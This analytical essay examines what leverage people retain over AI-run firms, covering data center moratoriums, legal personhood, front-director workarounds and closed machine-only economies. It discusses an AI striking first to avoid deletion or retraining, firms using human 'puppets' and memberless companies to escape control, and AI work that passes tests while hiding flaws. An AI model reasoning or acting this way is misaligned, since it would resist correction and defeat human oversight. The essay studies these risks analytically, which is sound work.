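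A state can close off more of the alternatives. Maine's legislature passed a data center moratorium in April 2026, but the governor vetoed it, according to Reason's *New York Becomes the First State To Ban New Data Centers* (2026). In July, New York Governor Kathy Hochul stopped new environmental permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more for up to a year. WXXI News' *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026) reported that the order would probably delay a 500-megawatt project in Genesee County. Tech:NYC, a group that represents Meta and Google, warned that companies would invest elsewhere.

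New York intends to use the delay to set its terms. According to Reason, the order calls for guidance on a community investment fund, paid for by developers, that could support childcare, schools or lower energy bills. Under a separate grid fund, developers could be required to pay for improvements up front and contribute to an insurance pool. Those payments could benefit people who own no land near the site. However, the state has leverage only over companies that still want to build there. The plumbers' and pipefitters' union also objected that the pause "kills good-paying union jobs."

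Texas could hold back more data centers because so many companies wanted to build there. On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered regulators to stop connecting new data centers to the main state grid until they had audited every project's finances, ownership, power and water use, and effects on neighbors. Large users had asked for 474 gigawatts, about 90% of it for data centers (Texas Public Radio, *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers*, 2026). The grid's record peak demand, set that July, was 91 gigawatts (Casper, *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*, 2026). But the requests greatly overstate what companies will build. The head of the state's utility commission had already said much of the requested load would never arrive, and Senate Bill 6 makes applicants disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in Texas.

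The pause got companies to answer questions. Only 28 of 377 data center firms had responded to an earlier state survey about power and water, according to Jacobs's *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*. Once a grid connection depended on the answers, 93% of 465 projects responded by early November, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. The two surveys covered different groups, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. The grid operator, ERCOT, then asked developers for permission to publish their individual answers, with no penalty for refusing. By December 3, six of more than 400 projects had indicated they were open to this, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

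The pause had large gaps. According to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), it did not apply to off-grid projects with their own power or to the roughly 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's region. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reported that about 300 large data centers could face delays. More than 1,800 projects were waiting for connections. Work continued at sites already under way. Oracle said in September that six of Abilene's eight buildings had been delivered, and Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that the last two came online around November 1.

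On September 21, Abbott tried to close one gap by telling the state's environmental agency to stop issuing air and other permits for data centers. Their gas-fired power plants also need these permits. According to a report by two campaign groups, which Kern cites, the agency had mailed preliminary approvals within days for three gas plants meant to supply data centers. Abbott's press secretary said no permits had been approved.

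The agency resumed normal reviews on November 16, ending an eight-week permit freeze more than three weeks before the audit findings were due. The first permit after that appears to have gone to SpaceX, for a $24 billion data center at Starbase, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. By then Abbott had lost reelection to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to halt data center approvals until legislators passed stricter laws. She takes office in January, so developers with permits pending have a reason to hurry.

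### Building beyond the reach of local owners

A developer that cannot get a grid connection can build its own power plant. Kern argues that the Texas projects under construction tend to have their own power and a committed customer, and cites a plant that Chevron is building to supply Microsoft without using the grid. Building its own plant removes the utility's leverage over the developer, but the developer still needs land, fuel and an air permit, so it has to bargain with a landowner, a gas supplier and a state agency.

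A developer refused in Tucson or New York can also go to another state or country. It then loses only the difference in value between that site and the next-best one, which a government that badly wants the investment can make small. To hold out for better terms, governments would need something like the hospitals' buying coalition, and each member would face the same temptation to make a separate deal. That temptation may be strong, since Oracle representatives have said that Abilene will collect about $30 million a year from the Stargate campus even after a tax reduction, although the Texas Tribune reported that only about 100 people would be needed to run it.

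Data centers in orbit are a longer-term alternative. In late 2025, Google announced plans to launch two test satellites carrying its AI chips by early 2027. A satellite gets sunlight without its owner having to buy land or a grid connection, but the owner still needs a launch site, a license to use radio frequencies and a steady supply of chips from the ground. Moving data centers into orbit would therefore leave people some leverage, but shift it from thousands of landowners and town councils to a few launch companies and licensing agencies.

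## Legal standing to own, contract and sue

A launch license is one of many things an AI-run firm can get only from a government. The diagnostic firm that reads the hospital's scans has to register as a company before it can sue or be sued. It needs title to its computers so that nobody can simply take them. It needs contracts that a court will enforce, because it may read scans weeks before the hospital pays. It also needs a bank account and, in most countries, a regulator's approval before doctors can rely on its readings.

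Hadfield and Koh note that even in ancient Athens, only registered citizens could own land or ask a court to enforce a contract.

The diagnostic firm can own property, make contracts and sue under current law, because a company is a legal person separate from its owners and managers. But the AI system that makes the company's decisions cannot own the shares or sign the tax return in its own name. The firm therefore needs some people to fill these roles formally, and they gain bargaining power from this only if they are hard to replace or keep real influence over its decisions.

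### Contracts that software makes

Programs have been making binding contracts for decades. Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999. Under the act, two programs can form a contract even if no person knew of the programs' actions or reviewed the terms. The act calls such a program an "electronic agent," but its official comments treat it as a tool and its user as responsible for the results. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also recognizes these contracts, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

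In 2024, UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which takes effect only in countries that enact it. Under it, the two sides can agree in advance to treat a system's output as a particular person's action. Otherwise, the output counts as the action of whoever uses the system to produce it, even if that user did not expect it. The exception is when the user could not reasonably have expected the action and the other side knew or should have known this.

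In 2017, a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine led its software to buy ether for customers at about 250 times the market price. The trading firm B2C2 had sold the ether through an automated program. Quoine canceled the trades, arguing that B2C2 must have known the price was a mistake. In 2020, Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled against Quoine. The majority asked what B2C2's programmer had known when he wrote the program, since the program only followed his instructions. That test would be much harder to apply to an AI system that works out its own prices.

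These rules work well for an AI-run supplier as long as there is a company that its contracts can bind. They work less well for an AI agent acting on vague instructions. Hadfield and Koh explain that the law seldom holds people liable for what they could not foresee or prevent, and that an employer or other principal is normally responsible only for what an agent had real or apparent authority to do. An instruction to make $1 million leaves the limits of that authority unclear. Hadfield and Koh suggest either registering each AI agent to a person or organization that is responsible for everything it does, or making the agent itself a legal person, with assets that a court could seize.

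### Places that rule out AI personhood

At least three US states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Section 5-346 of the Idaho Code, enacted in 2022, denies it outright. North Dakota's House Bill 1361 excluded AI from the state's legal definition of a person in 2023. Utah's House Bill 249, from 2024, forbids government bodies to grant or recognize AI personhood. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, proposed going further by barring AI systems from owning property or serving as company directors.

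In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most advanced robots, but in 2020 it said there was no need to give AI systems legal personality. Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had made a robot named Sophia a citizen, which seems to have been a publicity exercise. There is no well-documented case of a country letting an AI system own property or sue in its own name. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) says that under current law AI systems are the property of whoever creates them and have no rights or duties, however capable they are.

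The three state laws do little to restrict AI-run suppliers, because they deny standing to AI systems but not to the companies those systems run. A company can register in Delaware and do business in Idaho like any other, even if software makes all its decisions.

### Ways around the requirement

Growiec and colleagues list several ways an AI system could come to control income without becoming a legal person. Its parent company could authorize it to make decisions and agreements, it could act through human "puppets," or it could operate illegally. In 2014, the law professor Shawn Bayern proposed another way, through a company with no members.

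Under Bayern's method, a person founds a limited liability company and writes an operating agreement that commits it to do whatever a certain program decides. The founder then resigns, which leaves the program in control of a company that can own property, make contracts and sue. The uniform act on such companies, which many states have adopted, dissolves a company after 90 days without members, but Bayern argues that the operating agreement can override this rule because the act does not list it among those an agreement cannot change. The founder could instead set up two companies that own each other, so that neither ever lacks a member.

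Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, objected in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that courts would not read the statutes this way, because legislatures wrote them for companies with human members. Bayern replied in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019) that the result would depart less from existing business law than his critics suppose. The question remains largely untested in court.

*Algorithmic Entities* (2018), by the law professor Lynn LoPucki, argues that a program could lawfully have exclusive control of most kinds of company in most countries, not only companies without members. He expected such companies to have the greatest advantage over human-controlled ones in crime and terrorism. He also thought governments could not ban them, because governments often do not know who controls the companies they register. Congress tried to fix this in 2021 with the Corporate Transparency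 Act, which required companies to report the people who own or control them, but in 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

Few founders have a reason to use Bayern's method, because anyone who resigns from a profitable company gives up the profits. Using a human front is more practical. Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be human, and the United Kingdom requires at least one human director. A 2016 US Treasury rule required banks to identify at least one individual who controls a company before opening an account for it. An AI-run firm could meet these requirements by paying someone to approve whatever the system proposes.

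A director's pay should be low if almost any adult can do the job, but a cautious person might ask for a lot of money because directors can be personally liable for neglecting their duties. Directors also have powers, including replacing the AI system, so a cautious firm would prefer somebody unlikely to use them.

An even simpler option is an ordinary company whose human shareholders and directors delegate every decision to an AI. Andon Labs does nearly this at its San Francisco shop. Such a company has all the legal standing it needs, and people can take back control, at least on paper. Whether shareholders could do so in practice is a separate question about ownership.

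An AI-run firm might also try to avoid banks and courts. *The Robot Economy* (Arduengo and Sentis, 2018) describes how robots could trade through smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that carry out an agreement automatically. A robot posts a request, another accepts it and does the work, computers on the network check the result, and the payment goes through. Neither robot has to trust the other or rely on a legal system. But Arduengo and Sentis see no justification for letting robots own property, and would have them act only as intermediaries in meeting human needs.

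A blockchain can confirm that money moved, but not that somebody repaired a roof. A firm that delivered computers and wasn't paid would still want a court, or some other way to force the buyer to pay. Many digital currencies also depend on an issuer that has to obey the law. In 2022, one issuer, Circle, froze some of its dollar-linked tokens after the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency comes from. But in 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury could not use those sanctions against Tornado Cash programs that nobody could alter, because they were nobody's property. An AI-run firm could use such programs to put its money beyond the state's reach, but court officers could still find its data centers.

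### Rights as a reason to keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein argue that people should want AI systems to have legal standing, for human safety. They consider AI systems that plan strategically, have goals that conflict with ours, and could win a fight against humanity but can't be sure of it. The law lets a company delete or retrain such a system, and governments would help the company if the system resisted. The system therefore has a reason to attack first, and so do people who understand its position.

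One paper models the situation as a two-player game between AI systems and humans. Attacking means trying to disempower the other side permanently, and shutting down an AI system counts as an attack.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The numbers reflect four assumptions: a successful attacker gets the other side's resources, fighting destroys some resources, attacking is better than being attacked, and a mutual attack destroys more than a one-sided one. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing otherwise. If they leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 otherwise. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked.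 This is a prisoner's dilemma.

A right not to be deleted would not reliably solve the problem. Suppose humans still make the AI work for them but treat it better, so that it gets 1,500 by obeying and they get 3,500. Both sides would prefer this, because the AI would get only 1,000 by fighting and humans would get only 3,000 by leaving it alone. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would be too little to give the AI more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000. Humans would also give something up by honoring the right, so the AI would have reason to doubt that they would keep doing so.

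In Salib and Goldstein's example, an honest exchange between people and an AI is worth 3 to each side. Without courts, a buyer who takes the goods and doesn't pay gets 5, so nobody trades. If courts enforce contracts, cheating brings only 2. A successful attack is worth far more than one exchange, but it ends all future trade. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking. The AI would also need property rights, or anyone could take its earnings. And it would need the right to sue for deliberate harm, or people could get what they wanted by threatening it.

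However, the rights do not remove the danger of war. A side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing by trading, so mutual attack remains an equilibrium. Legal standing helps only if each side expects the other to keep trading.

The sum also leaves out impatience and the risk that trade will end. Salib and Goldstein note that discounting later gains would generally increase the number of exchanges needed. But if each exchange counts for 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, which is less than the gain from attacking. For trade to be worth more, the discount has to stay below 0.06% per exchange, or about 20% a year with daily exchanges but only about 3% with weekly ones. These numbers are illustrative, and larger gains from each exchange would raise the limit. The argument also requires that neither side knows when the last exchange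 will be.

A more basic limitation is that the game has only one AI player, so every exchange involves humans. In an economy with many AI-run firms, the same rights would let the firms trade with one another, and they could continue after getting rid of people. Suppose a firm gains 3 from an exchange with a person and 2.7 from a similar exchange with another AI-run firm. Without the person, the firm would lose only 0.3 per exchange, so it would take 16,667 exchanges to outweigh the 5,000 from an attack. If the other firm were just as good a partner, no number of exchanges would be enough.

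Salib and Goldstein reply in part that a single AI player may be realistic, because the first highly capable AI system might crowd out investment in others, and copies of it with the same goals would act as one. This reply helps little if many competing firms run on different systems. To the broader worry that AI systems would use their rights to gain power, they reply that the rights would do more good than harm wherever they had any effect. Fines and other penalties could also deter an AI system that has wealth to lose. But they concede that the rights would not protect people who had nothing left to sell. They rely on comparative advantage to keep human work valuable, though this argument is much weaker if the wage cannot cover a worker's food and housing.

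*Against Coercion* (2026) gives AI systems another reason to want legal protection. It expects several distinct systems to develop in different jurisdictions, and argues that each would want protection from the others as well as from people. Each would have an inalienable right to its computing resources and its weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. If so, AI-run firms might value courts even without human customers, though they might not need human courts. Hadfield and Koh point out that private arrangements for enforcing deals did much to help trade grow before modern regulation, and AI-run firms could set up their own.

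### How much leverage legal standing gives people

Even if AI-run firms need human law, their customers do not control it. The hospital can sue the diagnostic firm for breaking a contract, but it cannot cancel the firm's registration or license. A government can, and it could also attach conditions to a license or a data-center permit. American electric utilities, for example, commonly must serve everyone in their territory at prices regulators approve, in return for a local monopoly. Whether a government demanded the same of an AI-run power company would depend on whether the company or its customers had more influence over the government.

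Governments also compete for companies. After a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla in January 2024, Tesla and SpaceX moved their legal homes to Texas. The next year, Delaware's legislature made it harder for shareholders to challenge deals with a company's controlling owner. LoPucki expected this kind of competition to defeat any attempt to ban AI-controlled companies, since such companies could register elsewhere.

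Some places have already adapted their company law to software. A 2021 Wyoming law lets certain blockchain-based companies describe themselves as "algorithmically managed," and Tennessee, Utah and the Marshall Islands have also passed laws for such organizations. These organizations still have members, who often vote through software, but the laws suggest that a small jurisdiction might go further to attract registrations. Utah, despite having one of these laws, also bans AI personhood.

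A government has more leverage over business done within its borders than over where a firm registers. A diagnostic firm registered in the Marshall Islands would still need US approval to sell its readings to a hospital in Ohio, and a Texas court could seize its computers in Texas. To escape these controls, the firm would have to give up its US customers or move its computers. But if most of its customers were AI-run firms in other countries, it might lose very little revenue by giving up the Ohio hospital.

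Enforcement is harder when the government relies on the company. Suppose a hospital wins a case against an AI-run power company, and the company ignores the judgment. The court could fine the company or seize its property, and a regulator could revoke its license. But if the company supplies the courthouse, the police and every other hospital in the state, shutting it down would hurt the state more than the company's disobedience does.

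Governments already hesitate to punish firms that would be hard to replace. In 2012, the bank HSBC admitted to failures that let Mexican drug cartels launder money through it. The US government settled for $1.9 billion instead of prosecuting. A 2016 report by congressional staff found that Justice Department leaders had rejected an internal recommendation to prosecute, partly because they feared the effect on the financial system.

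The Californian utility PG&E pleaded guilty in 2020 to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over a wildfire its equipment started. The criminal fine was about $3.5 million, and the company went on supplying electricity to millions of people. It had to pay victims far more, in a settlement it valued at $13.5 billion, so the law could still take money from a supplier the state could not do without. But PG&E's managers needed courts and regulators to get the company out of bankruptcy. An AI-run firm that could trade without courts or regulators would have less reason to pay.

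A government can take over a supplier instead of shutting it down. In April 2022, Germany took control of Gazprom Germania, a subsidiary of the Russian state gas company. This gave Germany the subsidiary's offices, contracts and storage sites, but not the gas fields. Russia responded in May by cutting off the subsidiary's gas, and Germany had to buy replacements at higher prices.

A government that seized an AI-run power plant would have a similar problem unless it had human engineers who still knew how to run the plant or an AI system that would run it on the government's behalf. A government that had kept its own generators and trained crews could credibly threaten to revoke the company's license.

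## Whether AI-run firms could live on trade with each other

A power company can ignore a threat to its license if it does not mind losing the customers the license lets it serve. One argument that AI-run firms as a group could not reach that position is that somebody has to buy what an economy makes. If AI systems took all the jobs and people earned nothing, sales would collapse and the firms would have to stop producing. If this is right, AI-run firms would need people as customers long after they stopped needing them as workers, and they would have a reason to make sure people had money to spend.

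### The argument that production needs human buyers

In *The Lights in the Tunnel* (2009), Martin Ford, a writer on automation, expects an economy built on mass-market production to decline once machines do enough of the jobs, because across the market as a whole, the people who live on wages also buy the products.

The best-known recent version is Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), written as a memo to investors from an imagined June 2028. Brady (2026) names its writers as James Van Geelen, the firm's founder, and Alap Shah, an AI entrepreneur. They present it as a scenario, not a prediction.

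In the scenario, a company that used to spend $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI. The company saves $15 million, its AI suppliers gain $15 million, and its workers lose $30 million. White-collar workers hold half of American jobs and do about three-quarters of discretionary spending, so businesses that sell to consumers soon lose revenue. They protect their profits by replacing more of their own staff with AI. A product manager who earned $180,000 ends up driving for Uber for $45,000, and enough people like her become drivers that existing drivers' pay falls. By June 2028, unemployment is 10.2% and the stock market has fallen 38% from its peak.

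Meanwhile, output per hour grows fast. The memo calls the result "Ghost GDP," meaning output that the national accounts record but that never circulates among people, because machines buy no discretionary goods. According to Hybrid Horizons' *The 2028 Global Intelligence Dividend* (2026), the memo helped set off a fall in US share prices the day after it came out, when IBM lost about 13%.

No single firm in the scenario could break the cycle by keeping its staff, because it would pay their full wages while they spent most of the money at other firms.

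In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas illustrates the argument with an island of 100 workers and 10 owners who live on fish and coconuts. Once machines do all the fishing and harvesting, the workers have no wages. Each owner wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day, so the island sells 200 units. The machines could produce 10,000, but the owners have no reason to run them at full speed or build more.

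### What economists replied

Citadel Securities (2026), a firm that trades stocks and bonds, objected that Citrini's scenario breaks the rules of national accounting. Output equals consumption plus investment, government spending and net exports. If output rises while consumption falls, the other three must together rise by more than consumption falls. A firm that stops paying its staff still has the money, which it can invest, distribute to shareholders, pay in tax or give up by cutting prices. Demand would stay low only if governments persistently failed to redistribute income and firms also ran out of things to invest in.

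Citadel Securities also disputed the claim that nothing slows the cycle. If firms all try to replace staff at once, they bid up the price of computing, and they will stop once an AI system costs more than the person it would replace. This could slow the process, but it protects workers less if data centers keep multiplying. Other Wall Street economists argued that productivity booms have fueled growth in the past, according to Cingari (2026) in *Economists Challenge Citrini's AI Doom Thesis, Call It 'Allegorical'*. But in those booms, workers who lost one job could usually find another, which Citrini's scenario rules out.

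The accounting is correct, and it makes Ghost GDP hard to take literally, since somebody must buy or store each unit of output. However, the equation holds at any level of output, including the 200 units on Imas's island, so it cannot show that output would rise.

Imas also gives a numerical example. Labor receives 60% of income. Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners 20 cents, so 62 cents of an average dollar returns to firms as sales. People also spend a fixed 38 regardless of income. Output settles at 100, because 38 plus 62% of 100 is 100. AI then cuts labor's share to 5% and prices by 30%. Only 23.5 cents of an average dollar now returns to firms, and the lower prices raise fixed spending only to 40, because people already have most of what they want. Output falls to 52, and fixed spending would have had to double from 38 to keep it at 100.

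This version has no investment. When Imas adds it, the owners' savings can pay for new machines, but investment would have to rise from 15% of output to more than 50% to keep output at 100. He thinks that is unrealistic unless many more profitable investments appear. Without them, output falls to about 37. Still, he concludes that AI would probably not shrink the economy, because people keep finding new things to want, labor's share would probably fall less far and more slowly than in this scenario, and governments would probably step in first.

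Whether AI-run firms could live on trade with each other depends mainly on how much they can usefully invest. More nets and harvesters would be useless on the island because people already have enough fish and coconuts. But if a machine makes parts for other machines, its output has buyers for as long as the parts are useful. In Restrepo's model, output keeps growing as labor's share of income goes to zero, because growth comes from increasing computing power.

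In Citrini's own scenario, Nvidia reports record revenue, TSMC runs its plants at over 95% of capacity, and the large cloud companies spend $150 billion to $200 billion a quarter on data centers, all while American consumers cut back. Losing human customers ruins firms that make things only people use, but hardly hurts firms that supply other machines. An AI-run supermarket chain might therefore lobby for a basic income, while an AI-run steelworks might lobby against the taxes that pay for it. People would have some leverage while firms that sell to them were still a large part of the economy, but less as firms that supply machines grew.

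### An economy of robots and energy

A group of firms that can make everything they use up is a closed economy, which can grow without trading with anyone outside. The mathematician John von Neumann published a model of this kind of growth in 1937. In his model, firms make each period's goods from the previous period's goods and reinvest everything left over. Workers appear only through the goods that keep them alive, which are counted among the inputs.

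Suppose making a robot takes 0.2 robots and 0.6 units of energy, and producing a unit of energy takes 0.3 robots and 0.5 units of energy. Production uses up both, so a robot lasts one period. A robot maker starts with 100 robots, and a power company starts with 200 units of energy.

The robot maker trades 75 robots for 75 units of the power company's energy. The robot maker now has 25 robots and 75 units of energy, exactly enough to make 125 robots. The power company has 75 robots and 125 units of energy, exactly enough to produce 250 units. Each firm ends up with 25% more than it started with, and neither has sold anything to a person. In the next period they trade 93.75 robots for 93.75 units of energy and grow by 25% again. After ten periods they have more than nine times their original stocks.

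Both firms' accounts would show a 25% profit, because at the one-for-one price each firm spends 0.8 on inputs for every unit it makes and can sell the unit for 1. This profit rate equals the growth rate, as von Neumann proved it must when an economy of this kind grows at its fastest steady pace.

Suppose people take a share of everything the firms make and give them nothing useful in return, for example by paying with money that the firms can only spend with each other.

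| Share of output people take | Growth per period | Robots people get in period 1 | Robots people get in period 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 18.75% | 6 | 29 |
| 10% | 12.5% | 12.5 | 36 |
| 20% | 0% | 25 | 25 |
| 30% | −12.5% | 37.5 | 11 |

If people take 20%, the firms are left with 100 robots and 200 units of energy each period, so growth stops. Human customers of this kind slow production down rather than keep it going. But people might do better by taking less, because by the tenth period a 5% share brings them more than a 20% share, as long as they can still claim it by then.

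Korinek reaches a similar conclusion in his 2018 slides by describing demand differently. Economists usually count what people buy as consumption and what machines need as investment. Korinek treats both as absorption, the resources that a person or machine takes in to maintain, improve or multiply itself. A family's groceries and a data center's electricity are then the same kind of demand, and an economy without people can still have plenty of it. "An economy of the machines by the machines for the machines is possible," he writes, and the machines need not be conscious to absorb resources. *Growth Without Us*, a 2026 preprint by Sharma, likewise claims that AI-run firms' own purchases can take up everything they produce, without human demand.

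People might find it hard to recognize this growth. Korinek expects the prices of things machines need to fall faster than the prices of things people need. Suppose total spending stays the same while robots halve in price and food stays the same price. The same money then buys twice as many robots but no more food, so a family would see no growth even though the economy had doubled when measured in robots.

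### What one human input changes

The two-good example assumes that robots and energy are enough to make more robots and energy. At present, people do part of the work at every step of supplying chips and power. If each robot also takes 0.01 units of human work, and people can supply only 2 units a period, the firms can make at most 200 robots a period. They make 125 in the first period, 156 in the second and 195 in the third, and reach the limit in the fourth.

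Repeating the same production each period takes only 112 of the 200 robots, along with 240 units of energy, so the firms have 88 robots left over. Without the human work, the firms cannot make robots, and the power company has to stop because it uses robots. The workers therefore have a strong bargaining position. If they bargained as a group, had no better alternative, and split the surplus equally with the firms, they would get the value of 44 robots every period.

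The workers would probably want food and housing rather than robots, so the firms would have to produce these or buy them from people who did. AI-run firms would then make things for human customers again, but only because they needed something those customers could supply. People who took no part in the work, and had no claim on the pay of those who did, would gain nothing.

The firms would also try to use less human work per robot. If they cut it to 0.005 units, they could make up to 400 robots a period, and at 25% growth they would reach that new limit in about three more periods. To keep growing at 25%, they would have to cut the work needed for each robot by a fifth every period. Workers would regain their leverage whenever those cuts stalled, and would lose it if making robots no longer required any human work.

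Land would work similarly. If output grows 25% a period, it rises a thousandfold in 31 periods. Firms that still needed the same area for each power plant would run out of sites long before then, and whoever owned the remaining sites could ask for a large part of the surplus.

An economy that now serves people would also start with the wrong mix of goods. Suppose the two firms have 100 robots but only 100 units of energy. To restore the right proportions, they can make only 62.5 robots and 125 units of energy, while half of their robots stand idle. A sector with too many car plants and too few power stations could go through a similar slump after losing its human customers, even if it would eventually be profitable without them. The argument that production needs human buyers is therefore much stronger for the transition than for the long run.

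### Why firms would grow for its own sake

This arithmetic doesn't explain why anyone would run such an economy. Alexander doubted that loops of firms trading only with each other would arise, because nobody would pay to build one. But existing firms could move toward trading only with each other for several reasons.

An AI system might keep this loop of trade and reinvestment going because of its goals. If a board tells the system to maximize the company's value and sets no date for paying anything out, the system will reinvest whenever that brings the highest return. A system could also have goals that nobody intended, and more robots and energy would help with almost any long-term goal. But a system whose only goal was to complete the tasks people gave it would have no reason to keep the loop going once the tasks were done. It is hard to predict which kind of system companies will build.

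Competition could favor the fastest-growing firms whatever goals most AI systems had. Suppose 99% of production belongs to firms that give people a tenth of their output and get nothing useful in return, so they grow by 12.5% per period. The other 1% belongs to firms that reinvest everything and grow by 25%. Even if no firm changes its behavior, the second group makes about half of all output after 44 periods and about 99% after 88. The same process occurs in Ely and Szentes's model, which Hadfield and Koh describe, where the machines that copy themselves fastest crowd out human consumption.

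A government could remove the advantage by taking a tenth of every firm's output and giving it to people, so that all the firms grew at 12.5%. Firms in a country without the tax would still grow faster. The result also depends on people having nothing useful to offer. A firm may outgrow its rivals if dealing with people brings it a permit or a skilled technician that the rivals cannot get.

Human owners could also order the growth. Berkshire Hathaway paid one dividend, in 1967, in the six decades that Warren Buffett ran it, and its shareholders mostly did not mind because their shares kept rising in value. An owner who cares more about wealth or influence than about spending could let an AI-run firm reinvest its profits for a very long time. Such an owner could in principle decide to take the profits instead, whereas nobody is responsible for stopping growth that comes from competition.

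There is also a way for AI systems to use up resources without any of these motives. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* calls it a resource leak. It consists of AI work that only looks useful, such as software that passes every test but hides a dangerous flaw. The size of the leak is:

*X = (1 − τ)(1 − s)L*

Here L is the amount of work AI agents do, s is the share of it that people can verify, and τ is how closely the agents follow human intentions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the agents do 1,000 units of work, people can verify 60% of it, and τ is 0.9. The leak is a tenth of the 400 unverified units, or 40. If the amount of work grows tenfold while the verified share falls to 20% and τ falls to 0.8, the leak grows fortyfold, to 1,600.

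The model subtracts this leak from what the economy can consume or invest, so the agents compete with people for resources while measured GDP booms. The equation treats these resources as lost, so they do not add to the stock of computers and buildings, whereas the robot maker's purchases of energy do add to the stock of robots. If the leak took everything left after human consumption, capital would wear out and the agents would eventually run short of computers. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* therefore describes a way for people to lose out that might not last as a closed economy. The paper gives examples of similar but smaller failures, including Zillow's home-buying business, which closed in 2021 after its pricing program overvalued houses. It does not measure the leak's current size.

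### How much AI companies trade with each other today

Some present-day deals among AI companies look like closed loops. In October 2025, the chipmaker AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each, in stages tied partly to OpenAI's purchases of AMD chips. The next month, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft that would run on Nvidia chips.

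Money can go around such a loop only a few times. Suppose a chipmaker invests 100 in an AI developer, which spends all of it on the chipmaker's chips. If the chips cost 40 to make, the chipmaker has 60 left to invest again. The next round leaves it with 36, and after five rounds it has less than 8. The rest has gone to chip plants, equipment makers and power companies, which pay staff, shareholders and taxes. To keep going, the companies need new money from customers or from investors who expect customers later. In the two-good economy, the robot maker gets its costs back as orders from the power company, but the chipmaker's suppliers spend most of their money on other things.

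These deals can still make demand look higher than it is. An investor who sees the chipmaker's sales rise by 100 may not notice that the chipmaker supplied the money. That makes it harder to tell how much people are willing to pay for AI, but the companies depend on those people just as much.

Economic growth figures can also make it seem that machines have replaced consumers. Fortune (2025) reported that data-center spending was contributing more to US growth that year than consumer spending was. *Is AI Quietly Contracting the World Economy?* (Turkovic, 2026) relays a claim by David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, that AI accounted for 75% of US growth in the first quarter of 2026.

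A small part of the economy can supply most of its growth. In a $100 economy where consumer spending is $70 and data center spending is $1, a 1% rise in consumer spending adds $0.70, while an 80% rise in data center spending adds $0.80. Turkovic cites an estimate by Apollo Global Management that the largest cloud companies would invest about $646 billion in 2026, or roughly 2% of US GDP, whereas consumer spending makes up around 70%. Josh Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, thinks the larger claims about AI spending are overstated because many announced plans cover several years or replace other spending on information technology. He finds in the data that AI spending contributed only about 0.4% to GDP growth.

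Data-center spending is also weak evidence of demand from AI-run firms. A cloud company builds a data center because it expects to sell the computing, and its customers today are firms, governments and households run by people. Without those customers, most of the projects would lose their purpose.

Payments between AI agents would be more direct evidence of a separate economy. In Citrini's scenario, shopping agents pay each other in stablecoins, digital tokens whose value follows the dollar, to avoid card fees of 2% to 3%. Companies have begun to build payment systems for agents. In May 2025, Coinbase introduced x402, a standard that lets a program pay for a web service with stablecoins, and Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol that September. Google's system relies on a signed instruction from the person the agent is buying for.

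No good figures exist for the amount of trade between AI agents. Gondauri and Batiashvili say in *The Agentic Economy* (2026) that comparable worldwide data on tasks delegated to AI and on automated settlement do not yet exist. Even a complete record of payments could mislead. Two agents might settle a purchase of groceries that a person will eat. One owner could also run both agents and pass the same tokens back and forth thousands of times.

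### Two measures of dependence

Two figures would show more clearly how far the AI-run sector depends on people: the share of its output that it sells to the human-run sector, and the share of its inputs that it buys from that sector, including labor, the use of land, and permissions.

| Sector | Share of output sold to people | Share of inputs bought from people | What happens if people stop dealing with it |
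|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies today, which people run | Nearly all | Nearly all | Production stops |
| Robots and energy, with people taking 20% | 20% | None | Growth rises from zero to 25% |
| Robots and energy, with scarce human work | Could be small | Could be small | Production stops |
| Robots and energy, with no human role | None | None | Nothing changes |

The share of output that AI-run firms sell to people is easier to misread than the figure for what they buy from people. If people buy 20% of what the firms make but supply nothing the firms need, the firms don't depend on them and would grow faster without them. A large gap between the two figures is also a warning, because people have to cover it from their assets or by borrowing. If the firms sell 60 to people and buy 5 from them, people have to cover 55 this way.

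The share of the firms' inputs that comes from people would probably fall before sales to people did. People who lose their wages can keep buying from their savings, for nearly 19 years in one of the earlier examples. A government that watched only sales to people might see little change during that time, even though the firms already needed nothing from people.

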